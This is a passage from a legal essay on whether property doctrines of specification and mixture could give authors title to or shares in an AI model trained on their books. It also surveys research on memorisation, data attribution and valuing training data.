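In Kirchner's account, an employer counts as the maker of what its employees produce, so D's engineers would get no title. Kirchner adds that suppliers can contract for a share of the product. A seller of cloth on credit, for example, often writes into the contract that the buyer processes the cloth on the seller's behalf, and that if the buyer adds other people's goods, the seller gets a share of the product in proportion to the invoice. Courts generally accept such clauses, but many scholars read them as a pledge of the finished goods, under which the buyer owns the product for an instant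 and the buyer's creditors may take priority over the seller. If the rule covered weights, P could ask for such a clause when it licensed its archive.

### D's model under the three tests

Reversibility favours D, because nobody can turn a file of weights back into the library it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper did extract a Harry Potter book from a model, but that recovers one work out of a huge number and leaves the model as it was. Melting a bronze vessel, by contrast, returns all of the bronze. A small model that had memorised its entire training set would be a harder case.

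Relative value also favours D if the materials are valued at their licence prices. P's archive and S's works cost $40 million together, so D's work accounts for $960 million of the $1 billion, or 96%. Wetherbee's labour also accounted for 96%, or $675 of $700, while Hertin's share was 65%. Under section 950, D's processing is worth 24 times the materials.

Subtraction favors the maker, though, because it credits D with the whole $800 million by which the model exceeds the cost of its inputs. Some of that value may come from the books, and some from the shortage of rival models. If D were credited only with its share of the costs, it would have 80%, which falls between the two Michigan cases. Cooley gave no percentage at which title passes. The German threshold is lower, and D would still easily meet it, with $800 million of processing against $200 million of materials.

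D could lose on the question of good faith. Under the New York rule, a taker acts in bad faith only if it knows that the materials are someone else's and that using them violates the owner's right. D knew that it had not written S's books, but it is much less clear whether D knew that training on them was wrong while lawsuits over fair use are still pending. A developer that believed a broker's false assurance looks like Wetherbee. One that downloaded the books from a pirate site to avoid paying looks more like the distillers, at least as Wood's creditors described them.

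Even then, the whisky rule fits D's model badly. The New York court treated the whisky as the product of Wood's corn, so giving him all of it made some sense. But S supplied only 5% of D's inputs by cost. Giving S the whole model would give them 100 times the licence value of their works and leave P, which did nothing wrong, with only its fee. A court that wanted to punish D would probably award damages or treat S as part-owners of a mixture.

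### Pricing the data by the work that went into it

The value test depends on what the materials are worth, and licence prices are only one way to measure that. Suppose P's archive and S's works total 30,000 books. At $40 million for the licences, D paid or should have paid about $1,333 a book. But if each book took 1,000 hours to write, valuing that time at $25 an hour makes the materials worth $25,000 a book, or $750 million in total.

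D's processing is then worth only $250 million, a third of the value of the materials. This is well below the German guideline of 60%, so D would not become the owner under section 950. The processing falls below the guideline once the materials are worth more than $625 million, because the remaining $375 million is exactly 60% of that amount.

| Case | Materials | Finished thing | Value added, as a share of the materials |
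|---|---|---|---|
| Hertin's cordwood, per cord | $1.00 | $2.87½ | 188% |
| Wetherbee's hoops | $25 | About $700 | About 2,700% |
| D's model, data at licence prices | $40 million | $1 billion | 2,400% |
| D's model, data at the cost of writing it | $750 million | $1 billion | 33% |

Hertin got nothing in Michigan. Under German law, he would easily have passed the value test, and if the court accepted cordwood as a new thing, he would have owned the wood and owed the mining company about $1 a cord.

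A court applying property law would normally reject the $750 million figure. Courts value grapes at their market price, however many hours the farmer spent on them. There is another good reason to reject the figure for books, because an author writes a book once and can sell it to readers, film studios and several AI developers. Charging D the whole cost of writing would make one user pay for everybody.

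But the licence price is not neutral either. S never had the chance to bargain, and the price some authors accept is weak evidence of how those who would have refused value their work. If many developers train on unlicensed books, that also pushes down what anyone will pay for a licence, so D would be relying on a low price that its own industry helped to create. The value test needs a reliable price for data, which is hard to find, and estimates of what a given work adds to a model are also contested.

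### Why the maker, or anyone else, should get the new thing

Thomas Merrill, an American property scholar, argues in *Accession and Original Ownership* (2009) that the law often gives a new or contested resource to whoever owns the existing thing most prominently connected to it. Under two rules in the Institutes, a calf goes to the owner of the cow, and soil that a river slowly deposits goes to the owner of the bank. Giving the calf to the cow's owner prevents a race to grab it and usually puts it in the hands of someone who already knows how to look after cattle.

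The theory supports D fairly well. D designed the training run, holds the file and employs the people who understand the model, while any one of S's books is a tiny part of the dataset. Fagan reaches a similar result for autonomous AI systems, and argues that giving the maker of a traceable system ownership of it protects investment and keeps somebody accountable. That argument is about who should be responsible for a running system and doesn't address what the maker owes the people whose writing was used to train it.

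However, prominence depends on perception, and it can favour a contributor. If D trained a model mainly on one illustrator's drawings so that it could imitate her, most people would connect the model with her before they thought of D. The principle also gives more to people who already own things. A developer with a large model would keep acquiring whatever was developed from it, including improvements that depended on its customers' data.

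*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the closest American precedent on a valuable product made from someone's material without their consent. John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and in 1976 doctors at the UCLA medical centre removed his spleen. One of them, David Golde, used the tissue to develop a cell line that produced commercially useful proteins. The university patented the line in 1984, and a biotechnology company agreed to pay at least $330,000 over three years for access to it. Nobody had told Moore about the cell line or the deal. He sued for conversion, claiming he still owned the cells and so had an interest in whatever the researchers made from them.

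The California Supreme Court rejected the conversion claim. It held that Moore had not kept an ownership interest in the cells after their removal, and that the patented line was "factually and legally distinct" from them. It also worried that, because conversion is a strict liability claim, a researcher who innocently obtained a sample of the line years later could have had to pay. The court did let Moore sue Golde for failing to disclose his financial interest before the operation. Justice Mosk dissented, and thought that Moore at least had as much right as the defendants to exploit his own tissue.

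Moore's case treats good faith in the opposite way from the whisky decision. Golde knew whose cells they were and kept quiet, yet Moore got no share of the product. The court could reach that result because it denied that Moore owned the materials. S are better placed, since nobody doubts that they own the copyright in their books. But the court's concern about later users applies strongly to models. If S owned part of D's model, a hospital that had bought a diagnostic tool built on it in good faith might be using S's property without permission.

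Moore's remedy was a claim about consent. That is perhaps a better precedent for data subjects, who often complain that nobody asked their permission, than for authors who want to be paid.

### Rules for single objects and information that anyone can copy

The doctrine of specification decides whether the maker or the owner of the materials must lose when the materials are gone and only the new thing is left. Training a model on books does not use them up, so a court that refuses the books' owners title to the model does not deprive them of any books.

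This argument also weakens D's case. Specification gives the maker clean title because the old owner's rights in the materials end when the materials cease to exist, as section 950 provides. But S's copyrights do not end when D finishes training. If D's model reproduces a chapter of a memorised novel, the novelist can still sue, so even if D won completely under the old rules, it would have a model that it could not freely sell.

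German courts have also considered whether recording information on a tape creates a new thing. Helmut Kohl, the former chancellor, gave more than 630 hours of taped interviews to a journalist who was ghostwriting his memoirs, then demanded the tapes after they fell out. An appeal court in Cologne held that the recording had created a new thing. In 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, as Kirchner explains, because anybody can erase a tape and use it again. Kohl still got the tapes, on the ground that the journalist had in effect been working on his behalf. A disk that holds model weights is just as easy to erase. Kirchner mentions a view that would make an exception for products such as music CDs, whose recorded content gives them their commercial importance. But a disk with D's weights would at most be a new disk, and owning it would not let D stop someone from copying the file to another.

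Copyright, which covers copyable works, treats unauthorised makers worse than the law of physical things does. In *Blocking Copyrights Revisited*, Mullally (2013) imagines a playwright who turns an obscure short story into a prize-winning play. The story's author refuses to license the story because he was not cast in the lead. The playwright is responsible for nearly all of the play's success and, on Wetherbee's figures, would have a strong claim to the play. But American courts have often denied rights to people who build on a work without permission. Mullally thinks these courts misread the statute.

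Patent law has an arrangement that suits information better. If one inventor has a patent on the chair, another can still patent the rocking chair. Neither can then make rocking chairs without the other's permission, so they have to bargain. Mullally proposes something similar for copyright, in which the improver keeps rights in what she added and pays for what she used.

For D and S, this would separate title to the weights from the right to use the books, and neither side would forfeit anything. It would not solve the holdout problem by itself, because S could still block the model after training. The arrangement works well only if courts set a price when bargaining fails, which is why Mullally focuses on remedies.

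*Transformation in Property and Copyright* (Newman, 2010) argues that copyright should learn from the limits on physical property. People can generally see when timber has become something else, and the timber owner's wishes about it then stop mattering. Copyright has no such clear limit, and owners tend to claim any value that comes from their work. Newman would define a work as the coherent experience that its author designed. A use that conveys information about the work, or gives people a radically different experience, would fall outside the author's rights altogether.

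On that definition, D would probably be free to use most of what S's books contribute to the model, since a slight change in the odds of the next word doesn't give anyone the experience of reading a novel. A memorised book would be different, because a user who extracts it gets the experience the novelist designed. The same model can contain both kinds of material, so a rule meant to give clear boundaries would require someone to check the model book by book.

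The old rules would also apply when D owns the materials. Suppose a rival pays $2 million for answers from D's model and uses them to train a model worth $300 million. The rival has made a new thing, nobody can turn it back into the answers, and the answers are worth less than 1% of it. The rival owns its model under the tests of reversibility and relative value, just as D owns the model it trained on S's books. D's best reply is that the rival knew the terms of use forbade training on the answers. That is an argument about good faith, and S could make the same kind of argument against D.

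## Do people whose contributions are mixed together become co-owners?

Specification gives the whole of a new thing to one person and leaves the other with a claim for money at best, whereas the law of mixture can divide ownership between them. When wine from two cellars ends up in one vat, the owners may become co-owners, each with an undivided share, meaning a percentage of the whole vat rather than particular litres. S would much prefer this to a licence fee, because five per cent of D's $1 billion model is $50 million, while a licence would have brought S $10 million.

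### Wine, grain and consent

In Moyle's translation, Justinian's rules on mixture depend on whether the materials fuse. If two people's wines mix, or their gold and silver melt into one lump, they own the result in common, whether or not they intended the mixture. This also applies to different kinds of materials, such as wine and honey made into mead.

Grain is different because each kernel stays intact. If you and Titius agree to pool your grain, you own the heap in common. If it gets mixed by accident, or Titius mixes it without asking you, each of you still owns your own kernels, just as you would still own your sheep if they wandered into Titius's flock. Nobody can sort the kernels, so if Titius keeps the heap, you sue for your part and a judge decides how much you get, allowing for the quality of each person's wheat. Whether Titius behaved badly seems to have made no difference in Rome,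 according to *Dazed and Confused*, an article on accidental mixtures.

D's training set resembles the heap of grain, because each book is still a separate file and D could easily take S's books out. The model is more like the wine, since no particular weights belong to S. But the wine rule covers mixing by agreement or by accident, and D trained on S's books deliberately and without asking. Justinian's rule on specification seems closer, and it gives all of the mead to the man who made it. So the owner of the honey gets a share if he agreed to the mixing and only a claim for money if he didn't. This is an odd result, since it would leave S with less than if they had consented.

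### The wilful mixer

Under the common law, by contrast, a man who wilfully mixed his corn or hay with another's, or threw his gold into another's crucible, lost his whole share if nobody could tell the two apart. Cooley quoted this rule from the American jurist James Kent in *Wetherbee v. Green*. An honest mixer kept his share as far as possible. Cooley's examples are a man who thinks both parcels are his own, and one whose neighbour has agreed to the mixing but who picks up the wrong parcel.

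This penalty grows with the amount the wrongdoer put in, not with the harm done. Someone who mixes one stolen sack of corn with a thousand of his own loses a thousand sacks, while someone who mixes it with one of his own loses one. If a court found that D had acted wilfully, D would lose a model for which it had supplied 80% of the inputs.

In *Indian Oil v. Greenstone* (1988), English law dropped the penalty for wrongly mixing goods of the same kind. A shipowner's crude oil, left in the tanks from earlier voyages, had mixed with a new cargo, and the buyers of the cargo claimed everything that could be pumped out. The judge, Staughton, assumed that nobody had consented to the mixing but still rejected the claim. He held that the two sides owned the mixture in common and that the buyers were entitled to as much oil as they had contributed, plus damages for any loss of quality.

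Courts resolve any doubt about the quantity against the wrongdoer. In *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1988), Staughton compared the situation to *Armory v Delamirie*, an eighteenth-century case in which a goldsmith kept a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. Because the goldsmith would not produce it, the court told the jury to value it as a stone of the best quality. This rule could matter a great deal for AI, since D knows what it trained on and S can only guess. If D had deleted its list of training files, a court could assume the largest plausible amount of copying.

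*Glencore v. Metro Trading* (2000) extended the milder rule to new products. Metro stored oil for several companies at Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, and part of the dispute was about oil it had blended into different grades. The judge, Moore-Bick, rejected Metro's argument that whoever makes a new product owns it (the judgment is reprinted in Legal Guide's *Proprietary Remedies*). He held that a wrongdoer who blends his own oil with someone else's owns the blend in common with them, in shares that reflect both the quantity and the value of what each put in. If the wrongdoer blends oil from two other people and adds none of his own, those two own the blend and he gets no share.

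But the judge limited this to products that people can divide without destroying them. He contrasted oil with the fur coat in *Jones v. De Marchant* (1916), a Canadian case. A husband took eighteen of his wife's beaver skins, added four of his own, and had them made into a coat for his mistress. The court gave the wife the whole coat. In the House of Lords in 2000, Lord Millett said that selling the coat to split the money would not have solved the problem, because a sale doesn't change who owned it.

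A file of weights is like the coat because 5% of it is useless on its own, but the income from the model can be divided as easily as oil. An English court could treat the file like the coat and return to the old all-or-nothing rule, or it could look at the income and give S their percentage. The judgment doesn't settle which approach is right, and D could lose the whole model under the first.

S would also have to show that their books are still in the model in some sense. Moore-Bick accepted that if a farmer feeds someone else's cattle cake to a cow, or a steelmaker burns someone else's fuel, the owner of the cake or fuel can't claim part of the cow or the steel. The supplier in *Borden v. Scottish Timber* (1981) lost its title to resin that the buyer had made into chipboard, and one judge thought this was closer to consuming the resin than to mixing it. A book that D's model has memorised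 looks like an ingredient, but most of the books left nothing a reader would recognise, so they look more like fuel.

### Co-ownership by statute

Under sections 947 and 948 of the German Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Subtitle 3. Combination, intermixture, processing*, people whose movable things become inseparable generally own the result together, in proportion to what each thing was worth at the time. If one of the things is the "main thing", its owner owns the whole result, and the others are entitled to money under section 951. Things also count as inseparable if separating them would be disproportionately expensive. The only certain way for D to remove S's works is to train again without them, which could cost many times their licence price.

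German lawyers generally apply section 950, on processing, before these rules. If the data is valued at licence prices, D passes that test and owns the model alone. If a court valued the data so highly that D failed, P would own 75% of the model and S 25%, unless P could persuade it that P's archive was the main thing. It would be strange for P to end up with most of a $1 billion model after selling a licence for $30 million, and in practice the licence would almost certainly rule this out.

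Section 9-336 of the US Uniform Commercial Code also covers mixtures, but it protects lenders and does not decide who owns the product. If a borrower makes the lenders' collateral into something else, their security carries over to the product. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions* includes the section and an official example in which one lender has security over $300 of eggs and another over $500 of flour. The borrower uses them to bake cakes worth $1,000. The lenders share that value in the ratio 3:5, or $375 and $625, so they also share the value added by baking. Neither can collect more than it is owed, so a lender owed only $200 gets $200.

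The section applies to goods that are physically united, so it would not cover a model, but as an analogy it suits D very well. If a court treated S as lenders owed $10 million, the ratio would entitle them to a quarter of the model, but the cap would limit their claim to $10 million.

### Working out the shares

The table applies each rule to D's model. Where only data counts, the materials are P's archive and S's works, valued at their licence prices of $30 million and $10 million.

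| Rule | D | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman grain rule | No share in the model | Keeps its archive | Keep their books |
| Roman wine rule, only data counts | $0 | $750 million | $250 million |
| Penalty for wilful mixing, P has sold its claim to D | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
| Proportional shares, every input counts at cost | $800 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| The same, P has sold its claim to D | $950 million | $0 | $50 million |
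| Sections 947–948, if section 950 doesn't apply | $0 | $750 million | $250 million |
| Section 9-336 by analogy, P already paid | $990 million | $0 | $10 million |

Much of the variation comes from two questions that the old rules don't settle for models. One is whether P still has a claim after taking its fee. Moore-Bick held that people who agree to combine materials can also agree who will own the product, and that if they say nothing, a supplier who lets a manufacturer use up the goods has probably given up ownership of them. So P most likely has no share unless its licence gave it one. He left open what happens if two suppliers have each been promised the same product.

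The other question is whether D's $160 million counts. The mixture rules were written for owners of wine and grain, and D spent its money on computing time and salaries, which are not materials. According to Moore-Bick, English law has historically given a wrongdoer neither title nor payment for labour or for minor additions, such as the thread in a pair of shoes. But he thought the position would probably be different if the new product was substantially the wrongdoer's own work, and D could reasonably argue that its model is.

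A good argument against counting D's spending in full is that a developer could shrink the authors' share by being wasteful. Suppose D had spent $1.56 billion on training instead of $160 million, for a model worth the same $1 billion. S's share of the inputs would fall from 5% to about 0.6%, or roughly $6 million, although D had used exactly the same books. On the other hand, if D's spending counts for nothing, S get 25% of a model that would not exist without D, which would discourage investment.

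Measuring each party's effect on the model would avoid this problem but create others. Say the $1 billion model would be worth $980 million without S's works and $700 million without P's archive. S's effect is then $20 million, or 2%, and P's is 30%. But there would be no model without D's engineers, so their effect is 100%, and so is the effect of all the text combined. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, and somebody has to choose how to scale them down. If P and S had supplied similar books, each collection might seem to add almost nothing because the other could replace it, even though losing both would greatly reduce the model's value.

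A legislature could set co-owners' shares by counting contributions instead of valuing them. Under section 963 of the German Civil Code (Federal Ministry of Justice translation), if several owners are chasing their escaped swarms of bees and the swarms merge, each owner's share of the combined swarm depends on how many swarms they were chasing, regardless of the swarms' size. A similar rule for training data would be cheap to administer, but it would give the owner of a pamphlet the same share as the owner of an encyclopaedia.

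### What a co-owner may do alone

If a court did award 80% to D, 15% to P and 5% to S, sections 741 to 758 of the German code would let each co-owner use the model as long as this didn't interfere with the others' use. This right is much easier to exercise with a model than with a shared car, whose owners have to take turns, because S could run a copy on their own computers without slowing D down. But if S sold access to their copy, D's revenue would fall. The code doesn't address whether losing exclusivity counts as interference, presumably because its drafters were thinking of things like cars, which can't be copied.

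Co-owners decide ordinary management by majority, counted by size of share, so D would still choose the customers and set the prices. D could not substantially change the model on its own, or cut S's share of the income without S's consent. Heavy fine-tuning might well be a substantial change, which would give S a veto over the next version. D also could not sell the whole model without P and S, although each of the three could sell its own share.

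Co-owners also pay costs in proportion to their shares. If the model cost $100 million a year to run, S would owe $5 million, or $5,000 for each of the 1,000 authors. A novelist who expected a royalty might be surprised to get a bill. (What happens when co-owners disagree about shutting a model down is a harder question.)

Finally, any co-owner can normally demand an end to the co-ownership at any time, unless they have agreed otherwise. Under the code, the co-owners divide the thing itself if it splits into equivalent parts without losing value, and otherwise they must sell it. Copies of the model would be equivalent but would lose value by competing with each other, so the model would probably be auctioned. D might then have to bid against its rivals for its own model. This gives S some bargaining power, but less than a veto over using the books would, because S can never get more than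 5% of the price.

Copyright has its own co-ownership rules, which deal with copying more directly. Under American law, each joint author can use the work and grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, but must share the profits with them. An exclusive licence needs everyone's agreement. Under British law, any licence does. The American rule would let any one of the 1,000 authors license D's model to D's biggest competitor, while the British rule would let any one of them block every sale. American joint authors also own equal shares unless they agree otherwise, so if the 1,000 authors, P and D were all joint authors, D would own about 0.1% of the model.

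S would not qualify, though, because the US Copyright Act requires joint authors to intend that their contributions merge into a single work, and a novelist writing in 1998 had no such intention. Courts are strict about this even for people who worked together. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* had helped to rewrite some of its scenes, but an appeals court held that he was not a joint author because he had no control over the film and the people who did had never meant to share authorship with him. The weights also probably have no copyright for anyone to share.

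### Shared ownership by agreement

Contributors could bargain for shares instead of waiting for a court, and a few organisations are trying to arrange this, mostly for data rather than models. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines a data cooperative as an organisation owned by its members, who contribute data voluntarily, control its use together and share the benefits, while each member still owns their own data. POSMO, a Swiss example in Data Stewards' *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*, collects records of how people travel through cities. Its members buy shares in it, and it works with partners such as the city of Zurich. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) describes a marketplace for AI data, launched in November 2025, that is built around community ownership and consent.

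A cooperative like POSMO is in P's position. It can refuse to license its data or charge for it, but it gets a share of the resulting model only if the developer agrees. Working examples are also rare, which Hypha's *The Other AI* attributes to a lack of starting capital, the difficulty of complying with personal data rules, and problems of governance and technical compatibility.

Some projects promise contributors a stake in the model itself. Vana and Flower Labs announced COLLECTIVE-1, a model trained on data that users contribute. Vana's creator, Anna Kazlauskas, called it a "collectively owned system" in Vana's press release. That phrase could mean votes, income, a claim on the sale price or a tradable token.

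Because models are easy to copy, Project Tapestry can give each partner a whole model instead of dividing one among them. Partners train on data that stays on their own machines and send only weights to be combined, and any partner can then build a derivative model that it will "fully own and control", according to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*. This suits governments and institutions that want a model to use, but it would not suit D, which wants to be the only seller.

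*A Third Path Protocol Learning*, from the research lab Pluralis, proposes spreading a model's training and use across many participants so that none of them ever has the complete weights. People who contribute computing power would own part of the model and earn from its use. Keeping the weights split up protects that income, since any co-owner with a full copy could undercut the rest. But it also means that a contributor who falls out with the others can't leave with a copy.

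Companies negotiating with AI vendors have also found it awkward to divide ownership into shares. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in National Law Review's *Drawing the Lines* (2025) that dividing rights in an improved model according to what each side contributed may be impractical. It suggests giving each customer a separate copy of the model, with rights in the improvements to that copy, while the vendor combines what it learns from all of them into its core model. A bank worried about helping its competitors would lose much of the protection it wanted, because they may use the same core model.

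### Shares or fees

The fairness argument is that S's works helped make a model whose value nobody could have known beforehand, so a price fixed in advance is likely to be wrong. A share rises and falls with the model's value. If D's model turns out to be worth $5 billion, S's 5% is worth $250 million. If it turns out to be worth less than $200 million, S would have done better with the $10 million fee. Authors who need the money now might reasonably prefer the fee.

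Shares could also improve the authors' bargaining position. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* calls for "data equity", a stake for the people whose work trains the models. It argues that the market won't produce this on its own, because a company that paid for data would be competing with others that train on the same material for free, and because the law stops contributors from organising to demand better terms. It also says that no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme. That seems true of the large developers but is too strong if it includes small companies such as Vana. If RadicalxChange is right about the cause, individual developers are unlikely to offer shares voluntarily, and a rule would have to bind all of them at once.

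The main argument against shares is the cost of administering them. With 1,000 authors, S's $50 million comes to $50,000 each, which is enough to justify the paperwork. If the 5% belonged instead to ten million people who had posted on a forum, each share would be worth $5, and finding and identifying the owners and sending them the money could easily cost more than that. Each would also have a vote, a right to see the accounts and perhaps a right to demand a sale. D probably couldn't run a business with ten million such co-owners.

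An organisation could hold the share on everyone's behalf, as music collecting societies do with royalties. Project Liberty's *Data Co-ops as a Scalable Alternative to the Centralized Digital Economy* makes a related case for cooperatives, arguing that data becomes valuable mainly when people pool it. With a society like this, D would deal with one co-owner with one vote, and the society could spend the forum writers' money on something they all used instead of posting $5 payments. But the society would decide by majority. A novelist who never wanted to be in the model would still own a small part of it, and could be outvoted by members who were happy to be paid.

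## Can a contribution to a model be traced, valued or removed?

S can claim a share of D's model, or ask D to remove S's books from it, only if somebody can show how the books changed the weights. The old rules on specification and mixture raise similar factual questions about whether the materials are still in the product, what they were worth and whether anyone could separate them. Researchers have worked on these problems in AI models for years, mostly to debug the models or protect privacy. They are now much better at finding copied text than at valuing or removing it.

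### Books that are still in the weights

A model that can recite a book must have the book stored somewhere in its weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. Even at 90% per token, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%.

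Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most. Passages that met the threshold covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. But they covered less than 2% of most of the 200 books, and less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the pirated collection on which Meta trained the model, met the threshold.

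To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the test on books published after Meta finished training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed, and in one of these books no ordinary passage reached even a ten-trillionth of 1%. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the text is in the model, but it doesn't show how the text got there. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, but many websites quote those passages, so a model could have learned them without being trained on the novel.

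A failed extraction test proves much less. When the researchers lengthened the prompt from 50 tokens to 800, coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%. Exact matching also misses slightly altered text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that would never reproduce a certain passage word for word but had an 86% chance of producing it with at most five small edits. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of two in-copyright books from one of the four commercial models they tested, though most of their attempts on eleven such books yielded 10% or less.

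Researchers can also overstate memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper counted any match of five consecutive words, even one as ordinary as "two cups on the table", whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, so the text it searched for matches was roughly 100 times as long as the book. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper published the criticism because prospective plaintiffs were asking about citing the paper in court.

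Some people go further and describe the whole model as a compressed copy of its training data. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) defend this view in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, using Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Storing those tokens would take about 255 trillion bits, while the model's 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion. That is one bit of weights for about every 230 bits of text, far beyond the compression any program can achieve without losing information. So the model can hold only a small part of its training text word for word. The term "compressed copy" fairly describes what happened to *Harry Potter* but is misleading for *Sandman Slim*.

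### Estimating what a document changed

Users probably can't retrieve the text of most of S's books from the model, but the books may still have improved it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions, which could cost D another $160 million. The comparison would also be unreliable, because two training runs on identical data produce different models if their random starting weights differ.

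Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. The usual formula is:

influence of document d on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(d) is the model's loss on the document, and L(q) is its loss on the answer. ∇ is the gradient, which has one entry for each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the finished weights. Multiplying its inverse, H⁻¹, by the document's gradient estimates how far each weight would move if the document had not been in the training set. Multiplying each movement by the matching entry in the answer's gradient and adding the results (indicated by the ᵀ) gives the change in the answer's loss.

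Suppose a model has a single weight, the document's gradient is 0.2, the answer's gradient is 0.4 and the Hessian is 2. The influence is then 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.04. If the model gave the answer a probability of 50%, its loss was about 0.69. Without the document, the loss would rise by 0.04 to about 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of about 48%.

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian would have seven billion rows and seven billion columns, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a large model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested how well such methods predict the effect of removing data. They retrained a model many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data, and measured the correlation between the actual and predicted losses,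 where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. The best earlier methods scored 0.25 on a small image classifier and did no better than guessing when a language model with two billion weights was being fine-tuned.

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same tests. It fixes every random choice in training, then works backwards through the whole run, one update at a time, to calculate exactly how a slight change in each document's weighting would have changed the result. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for every answer studied. The method's accuracy also falls as more data is removed, up to the 20% that the researchers tried.

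*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by measuring combinations of answers in a single backward pass. A court dividing up a model would need even less computation, because one pass on the model's average score in a broad test would give an estimate for every document. But for D that pass could cost $480 million to $800 million, to settle a claim worth perhaps $50 million. And if all the books cost the same to license, S wrote a quarter of them, a larger share than Ilyas and Engstrom ever removed.

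Methods that need less computation can fail badly when many documents contain the same information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a small language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When a single document contained each fact, a popular method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents contained each fact, it found fewer than 10%. Simple word matching did much better, though only because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

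Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The usual gradient contains the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the words that taught it the fact contribute almost nothing to the calculation. Removing this factor and scoring only the most influential words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

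They also tested their correction on a separate set of real facts, by removing the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Removing the documents chosen by the best method reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 46%, so more than half of that accuracy remained. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using such scores for copyright or for dividing credit. That seems right, especially for common knowledge, which many documents repeat.

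### Dividing the credit

Even perfect predictions of this kind would be a poor basis for payment, because contributors who could replace one another would each seem to add almost nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, deals with this by considering every possible group of contributors:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

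Here φᵢ is contributor i's share and n is the number of contributors. The sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i, |C| is the number of members in the group, and v is the value of what a group could make on its own. An exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C arrive before i if everyone arrives in random order. In practice, one lists every order of arrival, records how much value each contributor adds on arriving, and averages each contributor's results.

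Suppose again that D's model is worth $1 billion, but would be worth $980 million without S, $700 million without P, and nothing without D or without any text. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Order of arrival | D adds | P adds | S add |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, P, S | 0 | 980 | 20 |
| D, S, P | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| P, D, S | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| P, S, D | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| S, D, P | 700 | 300 | 0 |
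| S, P, D | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 613 | 263 | 123 |

S get about 12%, compared with 5% when the shares are based on costs and 2% when they are based on the effect of removing S's works. S get more here because their books could largely have replaced P's archive. In the second row, S arrive before P, when D has no other text, and add $700 million.

The method always divides the whole value, but the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If D and one library are both indispensable, each gets half. If D's engineers and D's investors count separately, and both are indispensable, the library's share falls to a third even though the model is the same. Any rule based on Shapley values would therefore lead to disputes about how to group contributors.

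It would also need the value of models that nobody has trained. With three contributors there are eight possible groups, but with 30 there are more than a billion, and with S's 1,000 authors counted separately the number has 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou adapted the method to training data in 2019 by sampling some of the groups and measuring value by test scores. Chen and colleagues list this among the older methods whose estimates have often poorly matched the results of actual retraining.

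### What the data would cost

Payment could instead depend on what the data cost to produce. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what developers would have to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For most of the models, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 it would have cost about 300 times as much.

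The total is large because of the amount of text. At these rates a 70,000-word novel would cost only $150, but Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would cost roughly $24 billion. Kandpal and Raffel intended their estimate to be low. They value the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. Even so, three of the ten companies they looked at would owe more than their annual revenue.

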